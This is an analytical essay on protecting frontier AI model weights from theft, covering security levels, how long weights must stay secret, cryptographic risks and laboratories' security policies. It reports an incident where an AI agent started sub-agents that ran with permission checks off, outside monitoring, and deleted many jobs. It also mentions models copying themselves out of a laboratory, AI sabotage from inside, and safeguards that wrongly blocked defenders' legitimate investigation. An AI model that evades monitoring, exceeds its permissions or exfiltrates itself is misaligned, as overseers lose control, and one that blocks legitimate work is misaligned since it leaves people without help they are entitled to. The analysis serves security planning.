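The draft that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 shows how much is left to do. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a separate processor to keep other software out of their memory, and the makers of such chips don't claim to resist physical attack. The draft also leaves three large questions open:

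- Can a private company vet its staff well enough, or does it need the government's powers?
- Can anyone reliably detect training data that an attacker has designed to corrupt a model?
- Can long-distance links between sites withstand a state, even with several encryption devices in a row?

On training data, the draft says that a full solution will take research breakthroughs, so money and early planning may not be enough.

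The task force hopes to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. If the capabilities that worry Anthropic's leadership arrive in early 2028, they could come almost two years before that protection, and Karnofsky would be right even if the task force met its deadline. With the same progress on security, he would be wrong if the capabilities arrived in 2030.

### Nevo's national sprint

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo also says that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the highest-priority operations of capable states. He says the United States would be years away from having one even if national security depended on it tomorrow. He proposes a government programme, led from the White House, that would last two or three years.

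The proposed government programme would start with a study of whether an SL5 data centre is feasible. The Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would then fund small prototypes that could run models but not train them. In an emergency, these could also house a model that was found to be dangerous only after training. The government would then build and own full-scale facilities and run them with private companies, much as it runs its national laboratories. Meanwhile, research agencies would develop tamper-resistant hardware and ways to prove that software does what it should.

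Nevo puts the cost of the facilities in the tens of billions of dollars, compared with up to $1 billion for a single OC5 operation. That comparison overstates the defender's disadvantage, because one data centre could protect many models from many operations. He thinks companies won't pay for the facilities on their own, because they would bear only part of the harm from a theft, and a company that spent heavily on security would fall behind rivals that didn't.

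He also wants American intelligence agencies to attack important AI systems four times a year, using deception, break-ins and zero-days as a foreign state would. If each exercise had a 2 per cent chance of finding a particular weakness, eight exercises over two years would have only a 15 per cent chance of finding it. Testers who know the design and have employee passwords should do better, but even if they found nothing, there could still be a way round all eight layers.

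The programme is meant to give the country the option of SL5. Nevo argues that developing the tools wouldn't in itself slow AI progress, since nobody would have to use them until the need arose. This approach reasonably addresses the lack of products and some of the lack of time, but it leaves for later the question of what a laboratory would lose once it switched the protection on.

### What a protected laboratory could still sell

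Laboratories could lose staff if they tighten security enough to keep weights from the most capable states. Thiergart said that American security clearances take too long for the industry, that laboratories depend on many foreign citizens they can't replace, and that the government's usual rules for compartmentalizing information would reduce productivity too much. By one measure cited in AI Frontiers, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told the magazine that engineers ordered to move to rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead.

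Nevo replied there that SL5 would apply only to small groups working directly on frontier models. That would help a great deal with recruitment. But those groups would include some of the people other companies most want to hire.

Serving customers is the larger problem because it requires connecting the model to the internet. AI Frontiers notes that researchers have already recovered part of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries. Thiergart listed as an open question whether a laboratory at SL5 could keep answering outside queries at all.

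The later draft largely avoids this question. Thiergart and colleagues describe a network with no outside connections, used for training, development and internal work. Their main example is a laboratory close to automating its own research, which would earn more by using its best models to make discoveries in-house than by serving customers. Such a laboratory might tolerate the revenue lost by closing off its models. The loss would be harder to bear for a laboratory that needs this year's subscriptions to pay for next year's chips.

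Claude already processes classified information for the American government, and some people argue that a system trusted with such secrets should be safe enough for the weights too. Critics reply that China has broken into classified networks before and that states steal classified information fairly regularly.

They also pointed out that the same weights are stored in many ordinary data centres with internet connections. Suppose the classified copy has a hazard rate of 0.02 per year and the commercial copies have a combined rate of 0.3. The chance that nobody steals the weights in two years is 53 per cent. Eliminating the risk to the classified copy would raise it only to 55 per cent.

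One critic thought that shutting down the connected copies would end the consumer product and cost the company 99 per cent of its income. That figure has no source and is probably meant to convey scale. A laboratory could instead keep one model on protected servers for internal research and sell a weaker one. The same critic replied that no laboratory could do this yet without building new infrastructure, which would halt its frontier training for months or years. Nevo's prototypes wouldn't remove that delay, because they could run a finished model but not train the next one.

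### What AI does to attack and defence

RAND scored the feasibility of attacks in 2024 and warned that some scores could change substantially. It marked all five AI-specific attack methods as liable to change very quickly. AI can also change the feasibility of ordinary methods, because it changes what a team of a given size and budget can do.

Thiergart reported an early sign of this in May 2025, when someone had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. She said people had previously considered that a fairly high bar for a model. Models in late 2026 are much stronger than o3.

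If software can do much of the work of a skilled hacker, a criminal gang of ten may be able to mount an operation that once took a hundred people. Its budget would still put it in OC3, but a laboratory at SL3 could no longer rely on stopping it. RAND recommends four layers at SL4 partly because states have large numbers of zero-days. If gangs get large numbers of zero-days too, SL3 would need four layers for the same reason.

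Small changes in each layer compound. If better tools let attackers through each of eight layers 60 per cent of the time instead of 50, the share that gets through all of them rises from 0.4 to 1.7 per cent. If defenders gain the same advantage and the rate per layer drops to 40 per cent, the share falls to 0.07 per cent. Attackers also make more attempts when operations are cheaper. At the 50 per cent rate, and including the 2 per cent chance of bypassing the layers altogether, one attempt succeeds 2.4 per cent of the time, but ten independent attempts in a year would give a 21 per cent chance of theft.

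Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, and they have some advantages. They can read all their own code, test it continuously and delete what they don't need. Once they have fixed a flaw everywhere, no attacker can use it. Searching for flaws this way should help most in a small, isolated system, where there may be few enough flaws to find nearly all of them. It helps less in a large system, and Nevo says the code at leading laboratories can run to billions of lines.

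Nevo expects attackers to adopt new AI tools faster than defenders, who have to evaluate them, get approval and coordinate before using them on critical systems. But defenders are adopting AI too. In a survey he cites, the share of companies using it to manage cybersecurity rose from 17 per cent in May 2023 to 55 per cent in August 2024. Even after a flaw is found, it can stay open for years. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with media software on an employee's home computer, and the maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier. RAND's SL3 benchmark gives a laboratory up to seven days to install critical security updates on production systems. If a model can read an update and work out within hours how to exploit the flaw it fixes, attackers could have days to use that flaw before the laboratory installs the update.

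Some defences depend less on whether attackers or defenders find flaws faster. A slow cable limits how much data even a clever program can send, although the program might find a better way to compress the weights. Guards, rules that require two people to approve an action, and physical limits on output therefore become more valuable as hacking gets easier. AI may still help attackers deceive or blackmail the people these defences rely on.

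The model itself may also become a threat. Thiergart and colleagues want to address models that try to copy themselves out of the laboratory, and treat such a model as a kind of insider. Their first draft has no measures specific to this, though they say that defences against states overlap substantially with defences against a disloyal model. Thiergart doesn't think any system could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely, but she argues for strong containment because it could allow time to find something better.

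## How long weights need to stay secret

A laboratory that expects to lose its weights one day can still succeed if it keeps them for long enough. How long that is depends on the harm it fears. The required secrecy period for a particular harm ends when stealing the weights could no longer cause that harm. This can happen because defences have made the model's ability harmless, after some time D, or because the thief could get the same ability without stealing anything, after some time A. The required period R is whichever is shorter:

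R = min(D, A).

A laboratory that fears several harms has to plan for the one that requires secrecy the longest. Suppose it fears losing its commercial lead and also fears that the model could help someone attack a power grid. Only secrecy protects the lead, but rivals will catch up in four months, so that harm requires four months of secrecy. Protecting the grid will take three years, but an equally capable model will be free to download in 14 months, so the laboratory needs to keep the weights secret for 14 months.

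In this example, the laboratory loses its lead after four months and the grid is in danger after 14, even if nobody steals the weights. From then on, keeping the weights secret can't protect the grid. The grid is safe only if its owners finish their work before someone else publishes an equally capable model, and the laboratory doesn't control when that happens.

A developer protecting its competitive lead needs to keep its weights secret until rivals catch up. If the concern is that the model has a dangerous ability, the weights need to stay secret until that ability has become harmless or freely available.

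### How long a lead lasts

The competitive advantage of keeping weights secret from other leading laboratories can disappear within weeks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released a model in the first three weeks of February 2026, and all three scored between 155 and 157. The uncertainty in each score is larger than the differences between them. By the end of that month, none of the three companies could have gained much general ability by stealing another's model.

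A thief with no frontier model of its own would benefit for longer, until an open-weight model matched the stolen one. In May 2026 Epoch reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap in scores averaged 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those two models came out eight and a half months apart, so four months may understate the difference in ability.

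Newer figures for the lag depend on the day of measurement. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

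Claude Fable 5.1's weights needed to stay secret for at least 64 days after its release, which is how long it kept its lead over open-weight models. The full period is longer because the weights existed before the release, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If a laboratory uses a model internally for three months and then keeps its public lead for four, it needs to keep the weights secret for seven months.

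Epoch's average of four months for how far open models lag is probably near the low end. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would raise Epoch's average to nearly eight months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the gap at eight months for one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026.

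The lag could also grow. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Tom's Hardware) reported in late November that Chinese developers, who publish many of the best open-weight models, were finding it harder to rent advanced chips and to distil American models. It suggested they might fall up to nine months behind, and noted that Alibaba's newest large model, Qwen 4, is closed. If other developers stop publishing their best weights, the lag will grow even if their research doesn't slow down.

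Chip controls and defences against distillation slow rivals down, but they also lengthen the time a laboratory has to guard its weights, because a longer lead keeps the weights worth stealing for longer.

A lead also starts to lose value before anyone has fully caught up. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that raised Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. A company that needs only those tasks done has little reason to steal a better model.

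### Abilities that stay dangerous

A model that can help build a weapon can still give the same help after better models appear. How long its weights need to stay secret therefore depends on how long that particular ability remains dangerous.

The gap between open-weight and closed models has been measured best for hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones. On 70 short tasks, the better of the two, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. Open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025 had been six to ten months behind in AISI's internal tests.

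Two other estimates fall within AISI's range. Lyptus Research found a lag of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) put the lag at 6-7 months for GLM-5.3, the successor to the model AISI had tested.

The average lag can underestimate how long open-weight models will take to match a model that was a large jump over its predecessors. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview made one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts the model about seven months ahead of the trend. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind the trend, they will match Mythos Preview 13 to 14 months after April 2026, in May or June 2027. AISI warns that its results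 don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat such jumps.

In June 2026, Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open-weight models had already made it pointless to debate restricting Mythos. Tests of Kimi K3 the following month suggest that this was premature. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether the model could turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choice on the target, while the strongest closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

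But Uren had a point about easier targets. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result applies mainly to small, badly protected companies. Criminals can already use an open-weight model to rob such companies, so guarding Mythos does little to stop them. But a spy looking for new ways into Chrome would still gain a lot by stealing it. How long a model's weights need to stay secret therefore depends on the attacker, and can range from no time at all to a year or more.

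AISI says its tests support no conclusions about abilities other than hacking, so we can't apply these figures to biological weapons. It is easier to describe which safeguards a theft would remove. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and that it banned and reported accounts. Anthropic couldn't do that with a stolen copy, and whoever held the copy could train away its refusals. The founder of Mindgard, a company that tests AI security, told CBS that people have done this to every open-weight model.

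Some weights need to stay secret for longer than the model's capabilities alone would require. If a laboratory trains a model on confidential data that a thief could extract from the weights, the weights must stay secret for as long as the data must.

### Guarding one model after another

The survival formula gives the chance that the weights are stolen within the period they need to stay secret. The table uses the two ends of Greenblatt's range, an 80 or 90 per cent chance that the weights stay secret for two years, and assumes that the risk of theft is constant over time. The three-year period is an illustration, since nobody knows how long defences against a biological weapon would take.

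| Required period | What might set it | Chance of theft at the 80% standard | Chance of theft at the 90% standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | The average lead over open-weight models | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| 9 months | The same lead, if Chinese developers fall further behind | 8% | 4% |
| 14 months | Hacking ability at the level of Mythos Preview | 12% | 6% |
| 3 years | Help with a weapon, until defences are ready | 28% | 15% |

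The 96.3 per cent chance in the first row applies to a single model. If a laboratory replaces its best model every four months, it will guard six in two years, and the chance that all six stay secret until they are replaced is 0.963 to the sixth power, or 80 per cent. The laboratory therefore has a 20 per cent chance of losing at least one, the same as if it had guarded a single model for two years.

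If weights need to stay secret for only a short time, each theft does less damage, but thefts don't become rarer. If a model is four months ahead of open-weight models, a thief who takes one copy at a random point in that lead has, on average, two months before an open-weight model is as good.

A thief who stays inside the network does much more harm, because they steal every new model too. If the break-in happens at some point during the two years and nobody removes the thief, they get an average of 3.6 of the six models and hold the laboratory's best one for about a year. The laboratory has no lead over the thief while the access lasts. If it finds and removes the thief within four months, they get at most two models.

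Limits on outgoing data make ongoing access less useful to an attacker. Copying a two-terabyte model over a one-megabit-per-second link would take 185 days, and the laboratory would replace the model before the copy finished. A copy compressed to a tenth of that size would take about 19 days, when most of the laboratory's lead would still remain.

The number of models a laboratory has to guard depends on how long each one stays dangerous. If each must stay secret for three years and a new one arrives every four months, nine need protection at any time. Moving old models to cheaper, less secure servers once customers no longer want them is risky, because a thief looking for help with a weapon may not need the newest model.

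### Mosca's inequality and an encrypted copy

A thief who has only an encrypted copy of the weights can wait until someone breaks the encryption, a strategy that security agencies call "harvest now, decrypt later". The usual way to reason about it comes from Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician who works on quantum computing. Let

- x be the number of years the data must stay secret,
- y the number of years it will take to replace the present encryption, and
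- z the number of years until someone can break it.

Some of the data will become readable too early if

x + y > z.

An organisation that needs y years to change its encryption will keep using the old method until the change is complete. If the last file encrypted that way must stay secret for x years, the old method must remain unbroken until x + y years from now.

Suppose z is eight years and a laboratory needs three years to upgrade. Weights that must stay secret for 14 months are safe, since 1.2 + 3 is 4.2 years, well below eight. But if weights must stay secret for ten years and the laboratory encrypts them on the last day before the upgrade, a thief could read them five years too early.

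If somebody has already stolen a copy, y no longer matters, because upgrading doesn't change the thief's file. That file will become readable too early if x is greater than z, and the laboratory can't change either number. In the example, a file stolen today that must stay secret for ten years becomes readable two years early.

Suppose a discovery cuts z, the time until attackers can break the encryption, from eight years to two. A copy stolen today is still safe if the weights need to stay secret for only 14 months. But the laboratory needs three years to upgrade its encryption, and any model it encrypts the old way after the first ten months will be readable before its 14 months are up.

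The type of encryption also matters. Quantum computers mainly threaten public-key methods such as RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which two computers use to agree on a secret key over an open line. The file itself is usually encrypted with a cipher such as AES. The best known quantum attack on AES with a 256-bit key would still take about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is far out of reach. A quantum computer would therefore be little help to a thief who had only an AES-encrypted backup, but it might let a thief who had recorded the weights travelling between two data centres decrypt them, because the recording would include the key exchange.

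Nobody knows z for the public-key methods. The Quantum Insider's *What Is “Harvest Now, Decrypt Later” and Why Should You Care?* warns that data that must stay confidential beyond 2035 are already at risk. Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* describes practical quantum computers as years or even decades away. It also reports that US government agencies have until 2035 to move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, with earlier deadlines for the most valuable systems. The 2035 deadline allows a y of up to nine years. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) covers how agencies should plan the move but exempts national security systems, which follow National Security Agency (NSA) guidance.

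### The NSA's warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA said that AI had made some encryption less safe. According to its statement, quoted in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, American developers of frontier AI had told the government about "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". The NSA called these discoveries and the existing concerns about quantum computing, taken together, a "significant threat" to the systems that protect sensitive information.

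On the same day, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a calmer joint statement. After consulting the companies, they concluded that the recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question.

ITPro presented this as a disagreement within the government. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that the two statements addressed different questions, and he seems right. Encryption can be strong enough to protect today's traffic but too weak to protect a file that a thief plans to open years from now. The NSA said adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read later, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

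The warning is hard to turn into a value for z. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, the joint statement doesn't identify the affected systems. (SI stands for super intelligence, the US government's term for advanced AI.) The discoveries might affect a rarely used method or one that protects much of the internet. A laboratory with a missing encrypted backup can't tell from the statements whether its weights are in more danger.

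Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a different result, a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. A US official said this was not the discovery behind the NSA's warning, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, which carried a Wall Street Journal report. Experts said the attack fell far short of breaking either standard. Still, it means that researchers could also shorten the time until the replacement methods can be broken.

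The NSA addressed its advice to the owners and suppliers of national security systems, which doesn't include most commercial data centres, but the measures it recommended would suit an AI laboratory just as well. They include listing every place where a system relies on cryptography and making sure that algorithms can be replaced quickly, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. Systems that can't be fixed at once should be isolated and monitored, according to CBS.

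### What the time can buy

Any argument for keeping weights secret for a limited time depends on someone using that time well. The laboratory could discover a break-in, software makers could fix flaws, governments and companies could prepare defences, and states could negotiate. Some evidence suggests that each of these can happen within months, but most of it concerns the easiest part of the job.

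Detection is the weakest case because, in RAND's view, most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. If discovery takes two years on average and is equally likely at any time, a laboratory would notice only 15 per cent of thefts within four months. Late discovery still lets the laboratory remove an intruder who would otherwise take the next model too.

Fixing flaws looks more promising, because people can do it quickly once they know what to fix. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag the best closed models by four to seven months. It calls this lag a "preparation time", in which defenders can use the closed models to find weaknesses before attackers have anything as good.

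A fix can also help attackers until users install it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its research on the subject, includes an October 2026 report on the Firefox browser. Firefox's makers had published security fixes that had not yet reached users as an update. GLM-5.3 worked backwards from the fixes and produced working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, that required only one click from the victim. GLM-5.3 was free to download and six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, so keeping the best models secret would not have prevented this. To use the preparation time safely, software makers have to shorten the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it.

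Defenders also need to use the models. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's investigators first tried closed models. The safeguards on those models misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it, according to CBS News, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. A laboratory that keeps its weights secret to give defenders time has to make sure its safeguards don't block their legitimate work.

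Larger defences take longer to put in place. After private disclosures, the US government issued a public warning about encryption before any known attack. But the upgrade will take years, and ITPro cites a report that only 27 per cent of companies are on course to adopt the necessary protection in time. The NSA says some equipment is difficult or impossible to update after purchase, so its owners will have to replace it. A four-month lead would be long enough for the warning and perhaps for an inventory of affected systems, but not for the upgrade.

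Biological defences can be faster than that, at least against a known disease. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine just under eleven months later, in December. Most of the world waited much longer for doses. Someone preparing for a weapon that a model might help design would also have to guess which virus to defend against.

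Negotiation has a mixed record. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in June 1946, less than a year into its four-year lead over the Soviet Union, and the talks had deadlocked by the end of the year. Narrower agreements have come faster. The two governments agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, though by then both had nuclear weapons.

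## What laboratories, standards and laws now aim at

A complete security target specifies the asset, the attacker, the probability, the period and the cost. No leading laboratory is known to have published one. Company policies, technical standards and laws usually specify the asset and often the attacker, but they express the probability in words such as "most" or "adequate" and rarely specify how long the protection should last.

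### The attackers Anthropic plans to stop

Anthropic grades its safeguards by AI Safety Level (ASL) and has applied the third level, ASL-3, to its most capable models since May 2025. ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3.

Under the ASL-3 security standard in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard covers hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes states that target Anthropic specifically, for example by devising a new kind of attack or compromising an insider, and about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state and the ability to build new attacks from zero-days.

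Anthropic left these attackers out on the grounds that further tests should confirm that the model wouldn't make them much more dangerous. By this reasoning, weights don't need to be kept secret from an attacker whose abilities they wouldn't improve. That is reasonable, but it accounts only for the thief's own use of the model. A state that already has chemical weapons might gain little from the weights and still pass them on to a group that would gain a lot.

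The standard gives no probability more precise than "highly" and "most". It also sets no period for which the safeguards must hold, although management had to reapprove them at least once a year. Anthropic expected to need 5 to 10 per cent of its employees in security and related work to meet the standard. If it couldn't meet it, the company promised to pause the training of equally capable models and, as a last resort, to delete the weights.

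### The insiders left out in May 2025

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month that the company first applied ASL-3. It excluded every sophisticated insider and every insider compromised by a state, whereas the previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In its policy history, Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision to a footnote.

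The footnote defines an insider's sophistication by access rather than skill. A "basic" insider has no access to the systems that process the weights, while a "sophisticated" one has permanent access or can request temporary access. A skilled hacker in the finance department is therefore a basic insider, and an engineer who works with the weights every day is a sophisticated one, even if the engineer knows nothing about hacking.

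Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not require protection against theft by the people who can copy the weights. If there are 50 such people and they betray their employer at the same rate as the wartime staff at Los Alamos, 8 in 10,000 a year, the chance that at least one steals the weights within two years is about 8 per cent. Such a theft would not count as a failure of ASL-3. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop an insider with significant access, so a laboratory could fully meet Anthropic's standard and still fall short of SL3.

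Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. It was using ASL-3 to guard against two dangers. The first was that the model might help people with basic training make weapons. This would require large numbers of people to get an unguarded model, and Anthropic thought they were more likely to do so through a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights, so they hardly changed the risk. The second danger was that an AI system might sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't depend on theft.

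The argument about sabotage is sound. The argument about weapons is weaker, because one employee can put the model weights online, and Anthropic could fix a jailbreak but couldn't recall the weights.

Although the standard does not cover these insiders, Anthropic has defences against them. In October 2024 it planned to replace permanent access to the weights with temporary access, which would require a written reason, a hardware key and another employee's approval. It also planned to plant fake model weights as bait for thieves. It has never said how often it expects such measures to work against someone with real access.

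### Plans for one company and advice for all of them

In version 2.2, Anthropic also promised at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to prevent theft by states, for any model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. It never defined ASL-4 in detail, and it abandoned the plan in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had put ASL-3 in place alone and at a reasonable cost, but that the higher levels might be impossible without collective action. It cited RAND's statement that SL5 was not currently possible. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 to be easy to reach, but thought that would defeat the purpose. Instead, it separated what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do.

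The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and keeps this division. Its recommendations for the industry depend on what a model can do:

- If the model could help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon, developers should take precautions against opportunistic theft.
- If it could replace the scarce experts needed to design new weapons of this kind, security should be roughly at SL4.
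- If it could automate AI research, security should again be roughly at SL4, and controls should hold even against the most privileged employees, including the chief executive.

For the last kind of model, Anthropic wants developers to show that theft would not make anyone, "including those backed by top-tier states", significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. SL4 doesn't quite match that aim, because SL5 is the level meant to withstand leading states' top-priority operations.

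Under the recommendations, developers would also match their security to the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. Members of the regime would not need to treat each other as threats, so if China joined, the target could become much easier to meet without any change to a laboratory's defences.

Anthropic's own plan is more modest than the industry-wide recommendations. The company will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, research stronger security and record all critical AI development work. It says it can't promise to follow the recommendations on its own, because if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace.

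An appendix sets out when Anthropic would do more. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing a model that could automate AI research, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it can too. If just one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

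The first case may be rare, given how close the leading companies' models were in February 2026. The second requires detailed knowledge of competitors' security, which they have good reasons to hide. Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies. It also says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances, but this leaves the decision to the company.

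### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Version 3.0 introduced a public list of goals, the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. The goals are not firm commitments, though Anthropic (2026) says it will try not to weaken one merely because it can't meet it. In the edition of 19 October 2026, the main security goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. Anthropic added physical security to this goal in October because it is building more of its own data centres.

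Completing most of the planned improvements doesn't tell us how well the weights will be protected. The roadmap says security depends on the weakest link, and the unfinished improvements could include that link. Anthropic also says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers", so the probability in the target remains unspecified.

Anthropic would want the industry to be at roughly SL4 by the time its systems can automate the work of top research teams, which it thinks could plausibly happen as soon as early 2027. By that forecast, the deadline for its own improvements could be several months too late.

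In a separate set of "moonshot" projects, Anthropic is exploring how to protect against the world's best-resourced attackers. One was a small-scale trial of how the company would work under extreme security, including isolated networks. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that the trial's first phase slipped from 15 May to 30 September because the company moved people to the list of ordinary improvements. By May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

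In October Anthropic reported more progress than that suggested. It had built prototype environments and run real workloads in them to see how much they would reduce productivity, but its update gives no figures. It had also begun putting some of the necessary controls into its working systems, and planned to run inference in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on the corresponding physical security.

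The other moonshot produced a way to check that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. This could reveal that an attacker had swapped or altered the model, but it doesn't help against a thief who runs a copy elsewhere.

### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic now also publishes a risk report every three to six months. The second is dated 14 August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of it, describes an appendix on weight security. In that appendix, Anthropic confirms that its ASL-3 protections do not cover sophisticated insiders or states with new chains of zero-days, and says that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers.

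Anthropic expects the problem to get harder for three reasons:

- It keeps adding computing power from different providers, some with weaker security than others.
- Models are improving faster than defences, so attackers are becoming more sophisticated faster than anyone can reliably stop them.
- Stricter checks on customers and better defences against distillation make the other ways of getting an unrestricted model more expensive, so theft becomes more attractive by comparison.

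A laboratory that stops rivals from copying its model through distillation gives them more reason to steal the weights. It should therefore strengthen its protection of the weights at the same time.

The appendix lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to the weights, and a new login every hour for the most powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. This may well be sensible, since the details could help an attacker, but outsiders can't judge how well any particular control works.

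Two incidents in the report show how much Anthropic depends on noticing problems. In one, an employee whose AI use the company didn't log gave an AI agent a task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which ran with permission checks switched off and outside the company's monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletions, so an agent that had only copied files might have gone unnoticed. The company has since added controls that would probably have prevented this, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive machines.

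In the other case, contractors at outside companies exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use several models, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but by then Mythos Preview had been exposed for about two weeks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the warning came from outside Anthropic, and nobody took any weights.

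### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Companies rewrite these policies often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so the date of any clause matters. Four other large developers published security clauses in 2025. Their clauses describe the attacker less specifically than Anthropic's do, except where they borrow RAND's levels.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rated dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. Before release, models with either rating needed safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Models rated Critical needed them during development too. The security section listed practices such as layered defences, access limits and independent audits, but left OpenAI to decide through its own threat analysis which attackers to defend against.

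The same version let OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to judge that doing so didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, then announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. The clause makes more sense for restrictions on customers than for secrecy. If a rival publishes the weights of a dangerous model, OpenAI's weights are less worth stealing, and weaker protection might be reasonable. But if the rival merely guards its own model badly, weakening OpenAI's protection would give thieves a second target.

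Google DeepMind used RAND's scale directly. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 recommended security in line with SL2 for models that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that could substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. Anthropic recommends SL4 both for automated research and for models that could help make new weapons of mass destruction. DeepMind's target for weapons is much lower, since SL2 does not guarantee protection against insiders.

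In the February 2025 version of that framework, Google DeepMind recommended such measures to the industry and said that whether it adopted them itself might depend on whether others did. It argued that some safeguards are worth much less to society if only one developer applies them. This is true of safeguards against theft if the thief would be satisfied with any frontier model, but a laboratory with the only model of its kind would still get the full benefit of protecting it.

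Under its *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025), Meta would stop developing any model in the most dangerous category, limit access to a few experts, and protect the model from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. This is one of the few clauses to mention a limit on cost, but it names no amount, and a company can always say that a stronger measure would have been impracticable.

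xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) had the simplest aim, which was to prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. That names the attacker in a few words and rules out states altogether. It doesn't say whether an employee counts as such an actor.

### Control lists for SL3 and SL5

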